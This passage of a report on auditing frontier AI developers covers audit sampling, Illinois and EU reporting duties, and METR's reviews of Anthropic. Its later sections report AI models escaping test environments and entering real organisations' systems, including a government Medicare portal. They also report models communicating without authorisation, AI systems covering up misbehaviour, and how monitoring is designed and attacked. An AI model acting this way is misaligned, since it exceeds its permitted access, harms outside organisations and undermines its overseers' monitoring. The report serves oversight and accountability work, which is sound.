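The developers may also write the rules themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed setting up a standards body for the industry, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Developers know the technology best and could agree on technical methods faster than a legislature could, but they shouldn't also decide who is fit to audit them.

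In the meantime, Larkfield could pay a second firm, which the auditor doesn't choose, to re-examine a tenth of the auditor's working papers and publish a short opinion on them. This would add perhaps $50,000, or 5 percent, to the cost of the audit, and the auditor would know from the start that another expert might check any page of its work.

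## Carrying out the audit and writing the conclusion

Once Larkfield and its auditor have signed a contract, the auditor has to decide what counts as compliance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply criteria fixed in advance, but no sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI, so she will have to write many of her own.

### Turning duties into tests

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) compares three ways to check whether a developer follows its own framework. A reviewer can grade each promise as the company worded it. This is cheap, but some promises are too vague to break, such as Anthropic's statement in 2025 that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. A reviewer can also rate the company's processes on a five-level maturity scale, which is expensive and probably favours companies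 with good paperwork. A third option is to translate each promise into controls and test a random sample of them, as financial auditors do.

Testing controls suits Larkfield best, because two auditors who look at the same records should usually reach the same answer. The auditor might start with these criteria:

| Duty | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's framework: strengthen safeguards if 30 percent or more of novices complete the laboratory task | The stronger safeguards were running before the release | Dated test result, engineers' change request, release approval, server logs |
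| Larkfield's framework: run filters on every route to the model | On every day of the year, each route has a filter decision for at least 99.9 percent of conversations | Daily counts of conversations and filter decisions |
| Illinois: justify material changes to the framework within 30 days | Larkfield published a justification for each such change within 30 days | Version history, archived copies of the website |
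| Illinois: publish a transparency report by the time of release | The report was online no later than the model | Archived web pages, release log |

An auditor can draw on four levels of evidence inside a company, which Homewood and colleagues call structural (such as organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (process documents and internal reports), operational (staff interviews and demonstrations) and technical (logs and tests). Larkfield could have a clear framework and a completed change request but still be running the old filters, so the auditor needs the server logs to check the laboratory-task rule.

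Meeting these criteria wouldn't show that the framework is adequate. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the risk. The auditor should give separate answers on compliance and adequacy.

### Checking the whole year

On the day of her visit, the auditor finds a filter running on all five routes to Larkfield's model. This shows the control exists. To find out whether it worked, she compares each route's daily counts of conversations and filter decisions. On the contractors' route, she finds conversations but no filter decisions on 41 days, or 11 percent of the year.

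A simple checklist could miss whether a control operates in practice. Homewood and colleagues give a sample rubric for one objective, keeping a safety case accurate after release. Its five controls include a quarterly review of threats and two staff members who monitor the safety case, and the reviewer marks each control as implemented or not. That mark is adequate for the quarterly review, but the monitoring control would be marked as implemented even if the two staff members never read an alert. For each control, the auditor should record how often it should have operated and how often it did.

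### Sampling Penhallow's logs

Penhallow's auditor wants to know whether recruiters read applications before rejecting them. The logs contain a million rejections from the past six months. Software can compare the time of each rejection with the time the recruiter opened the application, and the auditor should run that check on every record. But a person has to judge whether the recruiter opened the CV or only a covering letter, which takes 20 minutes a record, so the auditor does this for a random sample of 59.

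She and Penhallow have agreed that fewer than 5 percent of rejections may be defective, and that she must be able to confirm this with 95 percent confidence. They took the figure from the risk assessment. About 40 summaries a month still contain an invented disqualifying fact. Suppose a repeated test confirmed that recruiters miss at most 9 percent of these errors when they read the application, and that they miss all of them when they don't. Penhallow would then wrongly reject at most:

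40 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.09) ≈ 5.4 applicants a month

This is below its limit of 12.

If 5 percent of rejections were defective, the chance of drawing 59 records without a defect would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. An auditor who finds no defects in 59 records can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of rejections are defective. The same reasoning applies to a filter that stops every test attack.

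One defect raises the upper bound to about 7.8 percent. The best estimate is still only 1 in 59, or 1.7 percent, but the auditor can no longer confirm that Penhallow met the criterion. She can't say that it failed either:

| Defects in 59 records | What the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 5 percent of rejections are defective |
| 1 to 6 | Neither that the rate is below 5 percent nor that it is above |
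| 7 or more | More than 5 percent of rejections are defective |

To allow for one defect and still confirm the criterion, she would have needed to plan a sample of 93. She can't simply check 34 more records after finding the defect, because that gives Penhallow a second chance to pass. A company with exactly 5 percent defects would then pass about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The larger sample is also fairer to a careful company. If only 1 percent of Penhallow's rejections are defective, the company has a 55 percent chance of passing with 59 records and a 76 percent chance with 93. The extra records would take about 11 hours to check and cost roughly €1,700 at the auditor's daily rate, which seems worth paying.

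#### Random choice and missing records

These figures hold only if every rejection had the same chance of selection. If Penhallow's compliance officer chose the records, he might pick the tidiest. Taking the first 59 from a Monday morning would prevent this, but would miss recruiters who skip CVs on busy Friday afternoons. The auditor should number the rejections, select the sample with a random number generator, and save the generator's settings so that another auditor can draw the same sample.

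Even a random sample can miss a lot. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspecting factory batches, points out that a batch can contain defects even when the sample has none. Among a million rejections, "fewer than 5 percent" could still mean almost 50,000 people whose CVs nobody read. If one recruiter handles 2.5 percent of the rejections and reads only the covering letters, the sample has a 22 percent chance of containing none of her cases.

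The auditor also can't sample a rejection that never reached the log. Suppose 6 percent of rejections happened while the logging service was down, and recruiters opened no applications during those hours. All 59 records sampled from the log could be clean even though Penhallow had broken the 5 percent limit. The auditor therefore needs a second sample from outside the log. She can pick 59 rejection emails at random from the mail server and look for the matching log entries. With 6 percent missing, she has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one gap.

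### Repeating Larkfield's evaluations

Larkfield's auditor repeats a random sample of the company's evaluations, plus the few on which Larkfield based its release decision. She first runs them with Larkfield's code and settings to check the reported results. She then runs them with her own prompts and tools to check whether Larkfield tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors must be free to choose their own methods.

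Suppose Larkfield reported that its model wrote working attack code in 12 of 100 attempts. If the auditor gets 19, chance could easily explain the difference, but if she gets 26, it probably can't, and she should check whether the model version, the settings or the scoring differed.

The laboratory study would be expensive to repeat because it took up to five days of work from each of 100 people. But she can ask two other biologists to mark a random 30 of the original plans without seeing the first marks. She should also compare the list of recruits with the list of results, in case Larkfield left anyone out.

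### Interviewing staff

Some problems don't appear in any record. For example, every engineer may know that filter alerts go to an inbox nobody reads. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management.

Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or own shares that would rise if the release went ahead. Some will worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Evidence from them that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence. Larkfield can reduce these fears by telling staff in writing what they may share. The auditor should choose some of the interviewees herself and speak to them without their managers present.

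It helps to ask for a demonstration instead of an opinion. An engineer who is asked whether she responds to alerts is likely to say yes. If alerts are going unread, the auditor will see it when she has to open the latest one and show what she did about it.

### Confirming which model customers get

All this testing is of little use to customers if they receive a different model from the one tested. An outsider can check only how the service behaves. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes such a check for coding agents. The verifier sends a fixed set of test tasks to a trusted copy of the model, later sends the same tasks to the service, and compares the two patterns of behaviour. A match supports the provider's claim that the service runs the same model, but doesn't prove which weights are on the remote server.

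These checks can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that related models may differ only subtly, and that a provider can hide the differences by using prompts or editing the answers. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing methods either miss models derived from the claimed one or accuse honest providers that made permitted changes. Making the tests more tolerant doesn't solve both problems.

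Penhallow has to rely on this sort of evidence about Larkfield's model, but Larkfield's auditor can inspect the model directly. She computes a hash of the weights she tested and compares it with the hash of the weights on the servers that customers use. If Larkfield serves a compressed copy to save money, the hashes will differ even though nobody has cheated, and she will have to test the compressed copy.

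*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a stricter check for public agencies. Before an evaluation starts, the processor computes and signs fingerprints of the model weights, software, instructions to the model and security settings. An outside verifier then compares the fingerprints with a list that the agency published when it adopted the policy.

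### Correcting errors and grading findings

The company should see a draft before the auditor finishes, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose the single defect in Penhallow's sample is a rejection that seems to have come before the recruiter opened the application. Penhallow shows that the recruitment system's clock was 90 seconds slow, and that the recruiter had read the CV first. The auditor should remove the defect and report the faulty clock instead.

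Companies have no reason to point out errors in their favour. If the document store's clock had been the slow one, some rejections made before the document was opened would look correct in the log, and Penhallow probably wouldn't mention the error. The auditor should therefore apply any correction to all 59 records.

Correcting a mistake in the draft is also different from fixing a problem the auditor found. If Larkfield repairs the contractors' filter after reading the draft, the report should mention the repair but still include the 41 days. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting the company's responses so that readers can see its objections and how the auditor dealt with them.

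The auditor then grades each finding. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades findings by their effect on the overall conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and a critical one is likely to change the conclusion. On this scale, a justification that Larkfield published three days late is minor. The 41 days without a filter are at least significant, and would be critical if Larkfield's case for releasing the model depended on filters running everywhere. Counting findings would be misleading, because one unfiltered route to a dangerous model matters more than ten late documents.

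### METR's reviews of Anthropic and three other developers

In the first half of 2026, METR completed three exercises that used parts of this procedure. It reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) then examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The Frontier Risk Report covered four developers.

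| | Sabotage review, March 2026 | Automated-R&D review, May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | An internal review, some monitoring results, the staff survey's questions and details of follow-ups | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI |
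| Method | Graded each claim on its information and reasoning, and stated whether METR agreed | Same | Combined METR's own tests with company information and public evidence |
| Result | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found significant weaknesses in the reasoning | Agreed that the risk was very low; found the report's evidence inadequate | Agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down |
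| Companies' control over publication | Redaction and a general veto | Same | Approval of non-public information, but not of the report itself |

#### Sabotage

METR objected mainly to Anthropic's alignment tests, because Opus 4.6 may have recognised them as tests. METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests. It also found little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

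METR's questions turned up information that wasn't in Anthropic's report. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 percent of them, and that staff had done a basic check of these by hand. METR lowered the severity of its concern as a result. Anthropic also revised its report after seeing METR's draft review. METR then reviewed the new version and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

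METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That track record is reasonable evidence in a review after release, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model.

#### Automated research

Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic would have had little basis for calling the risk very low.

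Five participants at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought this could push answers towards lower risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer.

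One answer in 16 makes little difference to the risk, but a reader of Anthropic's report couldn't have found the mistake. METR learned of it through correspondence with Anthropic. METR's updated review omits the miscount from its findings because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, so METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed either this review or the one on sabotage, but didn't. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them.

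#### Four companies at once

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the AI agents that the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the access it had let it set limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at each release.

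However, the companies could leave without public notice until they approved the use of their information, so a reader can't tell whether another company started the exercise and dropped out. If the companies with the weakest safeguards are the most likely to leave, a report on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its findings. However, a customer choosing between developers would want to compare them, and an audit against fixed criteria would make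 such comparisons hard to avoid.

### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Larkfield's might include these entries:

| Part | Larkfield's report |
|---|---|
| Scope | Catastrophic risks from every model in use during 2028, including the internal coding agent; physical security of data centres left out for lack of time |
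| Criteria | 64 criteria, each with the law or company promise behind it |
| Assurance | AAL-2: the auditor checked most of the evidence herself but couldn't rule out sophisticated fraud |
| Deviations | No filter on the contractors' route for 41 days; one justification three days late |
| Limits | Larkfield withheld part of the training data, so the auditor couldn't check it for the evaluation questions |
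| Redactions | Larkfield removed four passages, one of which supported the conclusion on the coding agent |

Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach a similar conclusion. This may be difficult in Illinois, which allows a developer to restrict note-taking and keep documents on its premises. The auditor should at least list the records she examined and where Larkfield stores them.

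The board needs the full report, but the public may get only a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that the summary is fair, because a company could otherwise publish the praise and leave out the 41 days.

### Clean, qualified and adverse conclusions

Financial auditors use a few standard forms of conclusion, which an AI auditor can borrow. Larkfield's auditor might write one of these:

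- **Clean:** "Larkfield met the criteria in Appendix A in all material respects during 2028."
- **Qualified:** "Except that no filter ran on the contractors' route for 41 days, Larkfield met the criteria in Appendix A in all material respects during 2028."
- **Adverse:** "Larkfield did not meet the criteria in Appendix A during 2028, because three of its five routes had no working filter and it released a model that exceeded its own risk limit."

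A qualified conclusion is appropriate when a serious problem affects one part of the company's compliance, and an adverse one when the problems are so serious or widespread that the company's claim to comply is wrong as a whole. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge, she should decline to give a conclusion and explain why. If only one criterion is in doubt, as with Penhallow's single defect in 59 records, she can qualify the conclusion by saying that she couldn't confirm that criterion.

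### The Illinois report

Illinois doesn't use these three forms. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, but doesn't define the phrase. A developer that receives a clean conclusion has clearly met this standard, and many that receive qualified ones probably have too. Larkfield's auditor should therefore explain how she interpreted the phrase, or readers won't know whether 41 days without a filter counts as substantial compliance.

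The report must also describe and explain any material deviations and give any recommendations. Levi and colleagues say the report must explain each deviation if the developer has not substantially complied. The statute requires this only for material deviations, but it does so even when the developer has substantially complied.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, and describe her methods and the information she reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls", so two auditors could examine quite different things.

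The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. An adverse report doesn't itself lead to a fine, but it may describe exactly how the developer broke the framework.

#### Publication and retention

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

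DLA Piper found no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials can request access, but the statute allows the same redactions in the copy they receive. Yet it also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have some. Without the full text, officials can't easily tell whether Larkfield removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

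Summaries also differ on how long the developer must keep the unredacted report. Levi and colleagues give the period as the life of the model plus five years. The statute's wording is "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", and it defines deploying as making a model available to third parties. If Larkfield stops selling the audited model in 2030 but uses it internally until 2033, it might have to keep the report until 2035 under the statute's wording, or until 2038 under Levi and colleagues' wording. "A frontier model" could also mean any of Larkfield's frontier models, in which case the five years wouldn't start until it had stopped selling all of them. Storing a report costs almost nothing, so Larkfield should follow the reading that gives the latest date.

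## Reopening the assessment after updates and incidents

Larkfield's audit report for 2028 covers the models and filters that the company ran that year. If Larkfield releases a new model in February 2029, customers will learn nothing about it from the report, even though the report is recent. Risk assessments go out of date in the same way, often sooner, because small changes can invalidate the measurements they are based on.

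A new version of the model is the obvious reason to reopen the assessment, but a changed instruction can matter as much. If a Penhallow engineer tells the assistant to keep summaries under 100 words, it may leave out foreign degrees to save space. A new tool creates new ways to do harm, such as sending an email to the wrong person. A change of users can also raise the risk. Penhallow measured how many errors its recruiters miss, but depot managers who hire drivers between shifts will probably miss more.

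### Which changes need which response

The cheapest response is a regression test, which reruns a fixed set of earlier test cases to see whether any results got worse. Penhallow could use a scheme like this one:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Small correction to the instructions | Regression test |
| Instructions that alter what summaries include | Regression test, plus new cases aimed at the change |
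| New dated version of the same model | All pre-release tests, including the planted errors, and a new risk estimate |
| Different model | Full reassessment |
| New tool, such as email | Full reassessment with new scenarios, and an audit of the new part |
| New group of users | Repeat of the planted-error test with those users |
| New purpose, such as choosing whom to dismiss | Full reassessment and a new conformity assessment |
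| A control that stopped working | New risk estimate without the control, and an audit of why nobody noticed |
| Serious incident | Investigation, reassessment, and an audit of the controls that failed |
| No known change for a year | Review of the scenarios, since applicants may have learned new tricks |

Penhallow should set its responses to updates and incidents in advance, for the same reason it sets its risk limit before a test. An engineer who wants to ship an update soon will tend to classify it as a small correction.

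Larkfield has less freedom because the Code of Practice requires it to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include giving the model extra tools, using more computing per answer, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, which could be a competitor's.

### "Substantial modification"

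Under EU law, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same company goes on using it. A change counts as substantial only if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. Penhallow can therefore write into its assessment that it expects to move to later versions of Larkfield's model, and list the tests that each version must pass. A version that passes is then a planned change. A plan as vague as "we may change the model" won't work, but how specific a plan must be is still unclear.

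A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Larkfield's model, a third is 10^26 operations, far more than Penhallow would use for fine-tuning.

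The American states use a similar phrase for a lighter duty. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, as Levi and colleagues explain for Illinois. California's statute doesn't define "substantially modified", so Larkfield has to choose a definition, and a narrow one would mean less work. A defensible rule would count any update that adds a tool, weakens a safeguard, or moves a dangerous-capability score by more than the test's margin of error.

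### A new model without notice

Suppose that in May 2028 Larkfield replaces the model beneath Penhallow's assistant but keeps the old name and version number, so Penhallow's log looks normal. The first sign of trouble comes from the check that blocks disqualifying statements with no source in the application. It usually blocks about 160 a month, or five a day. The new model produces these statements twice as often, and on the third day an alarm on the daily count goes off.

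The table calls for a full reassessment. Larkfield made the change, but Penhallow has to carry out the reassessment because it is the provider of the assistant. If the check still catches 80 percent of the invented facts, 80 bad summaries a month now get through instead of 40. The audit's upper estimate of wrongly rejected applicants therefore doubles from 5.4 to 10.8 a month. This is still under Penhallow's limit of 12, but the estimate doesn't count the effect of omitted foreign degrees, which the regression test shows are more common with the new model. The new model exceeds Penhallow's separate limit on disparities between groups. It also hasn't passed the tests in the conformity assessment, so Penhallow should treat the replacement as a substantial modification and stop using the new model.

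The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Penhallow should use this agreement to get 60 days' notice of any replacement and three months in which the old version stays available. Without continued access to the old version, Penhallow's assistant would become unusable when the replacement happens, even with notice.

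### From alarm to revised assessment

The assistant wrote about 20,000 summaries in those three days, so Penhallow now has an incident to handle as well as an update. It first contains the problem by turning the summaries off and having recruiters read the applications themselves.

It then suspends its normal deletion schedule, which would destroy the applications within weeks, and asks Larkfield to keep a working copy of the new model. Engineers will want to repair the assistant at once, but under Article 73 a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Switching the assistant off and copying its configuration keeps both the repair and the inquiry possible.

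Next, Penhallow uses software to compare the degrees in each application with those in its summary and finds 140 omissions. Recruiters had rejected 31 of the affected applicants. Two people who didn't make the original decisions read those 31 applications and conclude that nine of the applicants deserved an interview.

It is harder to decide whether this is a serious incident. The Act's definition includes an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and nine people losing interviews because of foreign degrees could amount to unlawful discrimination. Penhallow would be wise to report it. Article 73 normally allows 15 days, but only two for a "widespread infringement", which can include one that harms people living in at least two other member states. If the nine include applicants living in Poland and Germany, the shorter deadline may apply.

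AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* points out that Article 73 and its draft guidance cover what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate. Article 73 does at least allow Penhallow to send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

Penhallow has to offer the nine people interviews, because repairing the software won't correct the harm to them. It then adds unannounced model changes to its risk assessment and tests whether the alarm would also have caught a smaller rise.

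### When the reporting clock starts

Larkfield faces several clocks at once:

| Rule | Clock starts when | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The developer knows that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
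| California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours |

In Illinois, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a law enforcement or public safety authority within 24 hours. California has a similar rule. The Illinois trigger is demanding because a developer can't wait to finish its investigation before reporting. A company that discovers a suspicious transcript on a Friday evening has until Monday evening to meet a 72-hour deadline.

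The short deadlines apply to very few events. California counts four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use a similar list:

- access to a model's weights without permission that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

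A model breaking into a company and copying its customer records would usually be none of these. It fits much better under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly includes cyberattacks. In every case, though, the deadline starts to run only when someone knows about the incident, so a developer that never reads its logs may never face one.

### The Claude test incidents

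On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped them all the same day. It found three incidents the next day, informed the affected organisations on 27 July, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no connection.

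Anthropic responded quickly once it looked. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

The first account was also wrong in two respects. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Preparing for the outside investigation had therefore already improved the evidence. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

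The second mistake was the diagnosis of the cause. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. On 9 September it withdrew that diagnosis, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything or to pursue a goal beyond the assigned exercise.

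*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't establish that a model is misaligned, because closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. In this case, the benign explanation came first and didn't hold up. A company should therefore label its first classification as provisional, especially when it is the more comfortable one.

#### What Anthropic changed

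Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures beyond closing the internet connection, which would have been most of the remedy if the July diagnosis had been right. A new classifier looks for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and monitor it continuously. They must also give the model explicit limits, phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may prove false.

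Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far such simulations predict real behaviour.

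In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the internet access was intentional, sealing the environment properly would not have been a solution.

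#### The outside investigation and the missing logs

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents that Anthropic found. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. If the term began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it would have ended in early November. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, contained no report on these incidents, though the list isn't complete.

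The delay isn't alarming in itself. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, and that narrower early investigations could establish basic facts sooner. An early report on the timeline alone would have been useful.

Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked for the logs in August. On 2 September he complained that Anthropic had not released them and had not fully answered most of his questions. One of his questions was whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later it disclosed the fourth. Casar also objected that nobody outside the company could test Anthropic's assurance that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incidents.

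Anthropic published the transcript of the most serious run, but said in July that it couldn't release others at that time without exposing the affected organisations. That is a good reason to keep the transcripts off the internet, but a weaker one for withholding them from Congress, which could read them in confidence. Casar's complaint about detection is harder still to answer, because Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and nothing it had told him suggested that its own systems would have caught the incidents.

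### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's handling of an Australian case was much slower. An internal agent asked to research medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. It told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

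About 55 days passed between the breach and OpenAI documenting the incident, and another 29 before the email, 84 in total. Anthropic had taken three days over the second step. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

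The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A developer that has broken into a government system should report it by telephone, and agencies need a contact who will recognise such a call as urgent.

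The existing deadlines would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, because the rules focus on notifying regulators. If the case counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, the initial report was due to the AI Office in Brussels by 17 August. California's deadline probably never applied, because nobody died or was injured and the incident doesn't obviously fit the other categories.

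Australia is considering its own reporting rules. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, has a chapter on reporting obligations. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour, but has set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Any such rule should require notice to the victim as well as to the state.

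### Continuous monitoring or yearly audits

Anthropic's January incident went undetected for about seven months. A yearly audit could easily have taken longer to find it, and might have missed it. Larkfield's internal agents carry out 10,000 runs a day. If one run in 100,000 seriously breaches the rules, that is about 37 a year, and an auditor who reads a random 1,000 runs has roughly a 1 percent chance of seeing one. Only software can read every run, and it must do so in real time to stop one before it does damage.

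If the monitor catches 90 percent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, it will find 33 incidents a year but raise 100 false alarms a day. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand will be real. At 15 minutes each and $100 an hour, checking the alarms will cost about $900,000 a year, nearly as much as Larkfield's whole audit.

A second automated check can cut this sharply. If it dismisses 95 percent of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real ones, people read five alarms a day, which costs about $46,000 a year, and Larkfield still finds 30 of the 37 incidents. Anthropic's large search worked this way. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those.

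The estimate of 30 is optimistic if both checks make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The live blocking monitors caught it reliably. Larkfield should therefore have at least one monitor that checks only the agent's actions.

Penhallow's daily count of blocked statements is a much cheaper monitor, but it involves the same choice between false alarms and delay. These figures assume an average of 5.3 blocks a day and an equal workload every day:

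| Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Average time to notice that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks in a day | One every 22 days | 1.6 days |
| 12 blocks in a day | One every 4 months | 2.6 days |
| 15 blocks in a day | One every 6 years | 8 days |

Twelve is a reasonable choice. Three false alarms a year won't lead people to ignore the alarm, whereas waiting eight days would let through more than 50,000 summaries from an untested model.

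People learn to ignore alarms. At Anthropic, reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags that monitors raised on faulty training environments, which kept those environments in use longer. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's report that one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May, before the Hugging Face incident, and that nobody escalated it. Monitors also have weaknesses. METR lists exercises at both companies in which testers spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. It argues that monitoring tools need the protection given to security-critical infrastructure because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

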